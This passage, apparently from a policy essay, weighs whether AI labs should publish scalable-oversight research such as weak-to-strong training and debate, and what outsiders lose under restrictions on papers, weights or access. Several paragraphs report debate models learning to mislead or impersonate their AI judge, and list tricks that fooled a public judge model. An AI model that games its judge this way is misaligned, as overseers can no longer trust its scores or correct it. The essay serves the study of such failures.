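Some of this loss has already occurred. OpenAI's most disappointing weak-to-strong result, a PGR of about 10% on reward modelling, came from a mixture of the datasets that trained ChatGPT's reward models. Burns and colleagues list as an open question why results on language benchmarks were much better. The human ratings might be inconsistent, for example, or the small models might misjudge conversations in ways that are easy to copy. Outsiders can test such explanations on other data, but only OpenAI can test them on the original data.

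There is a partial public substitute. For *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), Le, Cao and colleagues at universities in Singapore and Vietnam trained reward models on six public preference datasets, two of them released by Anthropic. Three of the datasets were about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A Llama or Qwen model with 1 to 2 billion parameters labelled the data, and a student with 8 billion parameters trained on the labels. The team then tested each student on new examples from the same dataset and on the other two datasets in its category.

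Good results on data like the student's training data often failed to carry over to other datasets. One student outperformed its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on data like its training data, but by only 0.52 on another harmlessness dataset. In another case, the performance gap recovered (PGR) reached 1,537.5% on familiar data, a sign that there was hardly any gap to recover. Le and colleagues got better results by penalising the student when its internal representations moved far from those of the original model. This raised one student's lead over its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.60 to 4.41 points, though another student still trailed its teacher by 2.61 points on the same data.

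Outsiders can therefore study weak-to-strong reward models without OpenAI's data and find problems that a test on a single data mixture would miss, but they still can't explain the 10%.

Google DeepMind's 2026 debate result depends on a set of mathematics problems, a training algorithm and a version of Gemini that are all private. Kenton and colleagues did not run RLAIF at debate's slower learning rate, and only Google DeepMind can add that comparison to the original experiment. In a conflicting result from Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to mislead the judge. They can't repeat Google DeepMind's experiment without the private materials, although Google DeepMind could repeat theirs with public models and problems.

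### Ten follow-up studies under six restrictions

Companies could restrict this research in at least six ways:

- **Papers:** labs never publish their oversight research.
- **Code and data:** labs publish papers but release no code or data from their alignment research.
- **New open weights:** all companies stop releasing open-weight models, so a study has to use models that are at least two years old.
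- **Fine-tuning:** companies do not let outsiders train closed models.
- **Log-probabilities:** commercial services return text and nothing else.
- **Chat only:** outsiders can exchange text with language models but cannot train them, inspect them or get log-probabilities, even for old models.

The table shows how each restriction alone would have affected ten studies on theory, weak-to-strong training, debate and assisted judgement. "Same" means the study could have gone ahead much as it did. "Weaker" means it would have been smaller, less informative or much more expensive. "No" means no recognisably similar study could have happened. These are judgements based on what each team used.

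| Study | Papers | Code and data | New open weights | Fine-tuning | Log-probabilities | Chat only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | No | Same | Same | Same | Same | Weaker |
| Xue and colleagues | No | Same | Weaker | Same | Same | Weaker |
| EleutherAI | No | Same | Weaker | Same | Same | No |
| Goel and colleagues | Weaker | Same | Weaker | Same | Same | Weaker |
| Le and colleagues | No | Weaker | Weaker | Same | Same | No |
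| Khan and colleagues | No | Same | Same | Same | Weaker | Weaker |
| Recchia and colleagues | Weaker | Weaker | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Carro and colleagues | No | Same | Weaker | Same | Same | Weaker |
| Wells and colleagues | No | Same | Weaker | Same | Same | No |
| Arcadia Alignment | No | Same | Weaker | Same | Same | Weaker |

Withholding the labs' papers would have done the most damage, ruling out eight of the ten studies. This column is also the least certain, because it assumes that nobody outside the labs would have had the same ideas. Somebody probably would have thought of weak-to-strong generalization, though later. Goel and colleagues could not have run their weak-to-strong experiments, but they could still have shown that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Recchia and colleagues could have started from Cotra's proposal, which came from outside the labs, but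 they would have had no Anthropic result to challenge.

Theorists need little beyond the paper itself. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Charikar and colleagues, consists mainly of proofs and small experiments. Another theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), reports tests on GPT-2 models and on Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. It splits a public harmlessness dataset into three parts of about 4,000 examples each: one for training both models on correct labels, one for the weak model to label, and one for testing. These old, small models are already widely copied, so a ban on new open-weight models would hardly affect this kind of work.

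Withholding code and data would have weakened only two of the ten studies, those by Le and colleagues and by Recchia and colleagues. Le and colleagues had three datasets in each category, so they could test twelve combinations of training and test data for each family of models. Without Anthropic's two datasets, they could have tested only four. Recchia and colleagues would have lost the conversation records from Anthropic's trial. EleutherAI based part of its code on OpenAI's, but could have written its own from OpenAI's paper.

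A ban on new open-weight models would have weakened seven studies but not ruled out any of them. Old models can still be students, teachers or judges, but the results are weaker evidence about the systems that labs are training now. An older model might have suited Wells and colleagues better in one respect, because most of their problems were easy for Qwen3-30B, but it would also have been a poorer critic.

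None of the ten teams needed to fine-tune a closed model. This doesn't show that such access is useless, because researchers who can't count on it probably don't plan experiments around it, and open-weight models gave them models they could train instead. Wells and colleagues paid a commercial service to train the models, so they didn't need their own hardware. If developers stopped releasing weights, such a service would have no new models to offer.

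The log-probability column also understates the loss, because some teams had already adapted. Arcadia Alignment used open-weight judges so that it could read log-probabilities directly. With three turns, its design produces 50 × 50 × 20 = 50,000 complete debates per question. A judge that returns log-probabilities has to read each debate only once, for a total of about $3. If the judge returned only a verdict, the team would have to run it on each debate repeatedly.

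Without log-probabilities, this study would still be possible but more expensive. The team might need 100 verdicts for each debate to estimate a win rate to within about 0.05, because √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05. At the same price per verdict, judging would cost about $300 per question instead of $3. The debaters already cost about $500 per question, so the total would rise by roughly 60%.

Chat-only access would have ruled out the three studies that consist almost entirely of training. Even a fine-tuning service may not be enough. Le and colleagues, for example, use a penalty that compares the student's internal activity with that of an unchanged copy at every training step, so they need access to both models' internals.

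Restrictions would have affected experiments with human judges least. Carro and colleagues needed only the text of 200 debates and the consultancy sessions to run their experiments with 507 people, but they could not have run the experiment in which they altered the beliefs of open-weight judges. Recchia and colleagues would have lost nothing, because their participants needed only answers and conversations.

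The restrictions do more damage in combination. Researchers can use open-weight models when a company doesn't offer fine-tuning or log-probabilities, and published code is useful only to someone with a model to run it on. One company could therefore remove one kind of access without hurting outsiders much, but the harm would grow if another company later removed the substitute.

### What labs publish and release now

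In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The report cited seven current and former employees, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says managers delayed some papers for up to six months and blocked others. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the company held back results showing weaker performance by its own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

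These rules didn't stop Kenton and colleagues from publishing a 2026 study in which one Gemini model learned to fool another. Safety research may be treated more leniently than research on building better models, or this paper may have passed because debate reduced the problem. Outsiders can't know how many papers went unpublished.

Formal papers are rare across the industry. John Ioannidis and colleagues at Stanford examined 317 AI companies that had reached a valuation of more than $1 billion while private and found that 166 had never led a research paper, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. OpenAI received 39.4% of the group's citations, but only eight people in a company of about 4,500 had written five or more of the papers counted.

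This preprint had not been peer reviewed, and it leaves out blog posts and technical reports. In *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, 许 (2026) quotes Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, as arguing that where work is published matters less than whether others get enough code, data or weights to check it. Oversight research supports his argument. Anthropic described its automated weak-to-strong experiment on a blog but released the materials, so outsiders can repeat it more easily than Google DeepMind's debate study, which was written up formally.

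Access to the strongest models has become slower and more selective. Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations because the model could find serious security flaws. It also cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that the most advanced models were the least transparent about their training. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, drawing on other outlets, reports that in June OpenAI's chief executive told staff the US government would approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer during a preview period. OpenAI hoped for a general release a couple of weeks after that.

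Delaying a model's release by weeks would do oversight researchers little harm. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 and Arcadia Alignment used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both could buy access as ordinary customers. Keeping models inside the labs indefinitely would matter more, because outsiders would be testing oversight on systems less capable than the ones that most need it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that by November 2026 staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or whether to train new ones at all.

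Researchers who rely on open weights already have this problem, because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In recent work, they study debates at the level of current commercial models by paying for a closed model to argue and using an open-weight model as the judge. When they want to train the debaters, they have to use a less capable open-weight model. The lag matters much less for weak-to-strong experiments, which can use any pair of models in which one is stronger than the other.

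Labs have also begun to offer selected evaluators deeper access. Anthropic plans to let them use internal systems in much the way its own risk teams do, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. The terms for publishing their findings are less settled. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. On 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in some of the talks.

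Anthropic told Reuters that returning evaluators control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it removes confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the whole text, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major cuts. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for independent reviews, broad access to models and protection from retaliation, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

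These negotiations concern evaluations of a lab's own systems, while an oversight experiment may require training a model or trying to make it fool a judge. But the same dispute over publication would arise if a lab let an outside team rerun one of its private experiments.

### Reasons to keep some of this work private

Weak-to-strong methods could have commercial value. Burns and colleagues pointed out that a way to align GPT-4 with weak supervision would be useful immediately, long before anyone builds a superhuman model. A method that gets accurate behaviour from cheap labels would improve any company's product, so a careful lab that publishes one may help a careless competitor catch up. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas says in the article by 许 that patents protect drug companies when they publish, but AI companies usually gain little by disclosing technical advances. A well-known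 example is Google's 2017 paper on the architecture behind today's language models, which other companies use without paying Google.

The published results suggest that a competitor would gain little today by copying new weak-to-strong methods. Most of them, like Google DeepMind's debate training, have added only a few percentage points, and the one Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 didn't clearly help. Debate training also complicates the software, and Kenton and colleagues note that giving the proposer and critic separate weights would double the memory required.

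This answer has two weaknesses. First, labs may publish the methods that don't help their products and withhold those that do. The public record would then look harmless whatever the labs had found. Second, the answer will no longer hold if the research succeeds. A debate method that stayed reliable on open-ended work would be valuable both for safety and for selling AI systems that do research, and no experiment can separate the two uses. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the same publication that either openness or secrecy could speed up the development of harmful models.

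Publishing weaknesses in AI judges could also help people get bad work past them. Kenton and colleagues describe tricks that worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model anyone can use, such as text that impersonates the judge and claims it is already convinced. Carro and colleagues found that when a panel of judges, all copies of the same model, discussed a question, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. Descriptions of such tricks might also end up in future models' training data.

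But models find these tricks without reading about them. Google DeepMind's proposer learned from the reward alone to impersonate the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that even debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. A developer who hasn't heard of the problem is therefore likely to run into it, and may not notice, because the reward keeps rising.

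That reply applies better to training than to deliberate attacks. Someone who wants to fool a judge in a working product usually can't run thousands of training steps against it, so a published list of tricks would save them real effort. Delaying publication briefly while developers protect the judge would make sense for a specific trick, but less sense for a general finding that has no quick fix, such as that judges prefer long and emphatic criticism.

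Labs might also keep much of the benefit by sharing results privately with one another and with government institutes. The community is small, and its members already exchange advice and move between employers. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and each relaxed some safeguards to allow this. They published the results, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports, but they could have kept the exchange private.

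Commercial rivalry limits such arrangements. That same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude because OpenAI's technical staff had used its coding tools in breach of Anthropic's terms, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*. OpenAI said its use was normal industry practice. Anthropic kept access open for safety testing, so such testing can apparently continue even when rivals are in a dispute. But this testing covered finished models, and sharing an unpublished training method would give a competitor much more than that.

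Private sharing also requires a lab to know in advance who will find something useful. Four of the ten teams in the table (Khan's, Recchia's, Wells's and Arcadia Alignment) had clear links to a lab or to people who advise on this research, so a private network might well have included them. It would have been less likely to include Carro's team in Buenos Aires, a group of volunteers and researchers such as EleutherAI, or theorists with no record in AI safety.

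Supporters of private sharing can fairly argue that, if the only goal is to inform labs, a private network might preserve most of the work labs have visibly used. Google DeepMind's 2026 paper discusses work by Khan, Wells and Arcadia Alignment, all from connected teams, and labs are not known to have used EleutherAI's replication or the theory by Charikar and colleagues. But a private network would preserve much less of the outside checking, because people who depend on a lab's invitation have a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

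Open weights raise a more serious concern than papers do, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards or retrain it for harmful purposes, and the developer can't take it back. For weak-to-strong research, this supports limiting only the most capable models, since most outside teams have used students with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Debate training is harder to accommodate under that limit, because small models may give misleading results. The proposer has to be able to improve at a difficult task, and the critic has to find errors that a judge would miss.

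### Options between open and closed

A lab can withhold its most sensitive material and still let others check much of its work.

| Option | What the lab keeps | What outsiders can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month delay | A head start | Everything, later | Errors go uncorrected for longer |
| Code without weights | Its models and data | Run the same procedure on other models | Depends on someone else releasing weights |
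| Vetted access | Its models and data, protected by contract | Run missing comparisons on the original system | The lab chooses the researchers and may control what they publish |
| Small open testbed | All its production models and data | Repeat experiments and compare methods cheaply | Results may not carry over to large models |

All ten studies would still have been possible with a six-month delay. Charikar and colleagues, for example, would probably have posted their paper around November 2024 instead of in May. The total delay grows when labs and outsiders build on each other's work in turn, because every lab paper in the sequence adds another wait. A six-month delay also matters more than it used to, because a lab that uses AI agents for research could do a lot of misdirected work before anyone outside saw the first result.

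In 2023, OpenAI did something close to releasing its weak-to-strong code without model weights. This worked because outsiders could run the code on models released by Meta, Alibaba and others. Google DeepMind could do the same for debate by releasing its training procedure with a version that runs on open-weight models. The procedure may be worth more to a competitor than the weak-to-strong code was, because it includes a general reinforcement learning method. A simplified version without the private algorithm would reveal less but still let outsiders test the word limits, the learning rate and the difficulty of the problems.

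Vetted access is the only one of the four options that could settle questions about the private experiments. An outside researcher could examine the ChatGPT preference data to find out why PGR was so low, without taking the conversations away. How useful this was would depend on the terms. When OpenAI prepared the report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, it changed the structure, tone and emphasis and removed unpublished data, according to РБК-Україна. The researchers said their main conclusions stayed the same, but readers have to take that on trust. For a replication, the lab and the researcher could agree on the analysis beforehand and commit to publishing the main figures whatever they turned out to be. The lab could then remove trade secrets without being able to hide a failed result.

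Keeping small testbeds open would protect the most outside research at the lowest cost. Anthropic's environment for weak-to-strong research lets a university compare methods without access to Claude's weights. But the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that a method that scores well there may not work on a production model. Testbeds would be more informative if they included several datasets, since Le and colleagues found failures that appear only when a student model moves from one dataset to another.

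Outsiders could continue nearly all of their current weak-to-strong research with a testbed and timely publication. Research on debate training needs more, because its main result comes from a system that only one company can run. With a simplified version of the code, an outside team could compare debate and RLAIF at the same learning rate on an open-weight model. Google DeepMind would have to test whether the result also holds for Gemini by running RLAIF once more at the slower rate and publishing the accuracy curve. This would reveal very little about how it trains its models.
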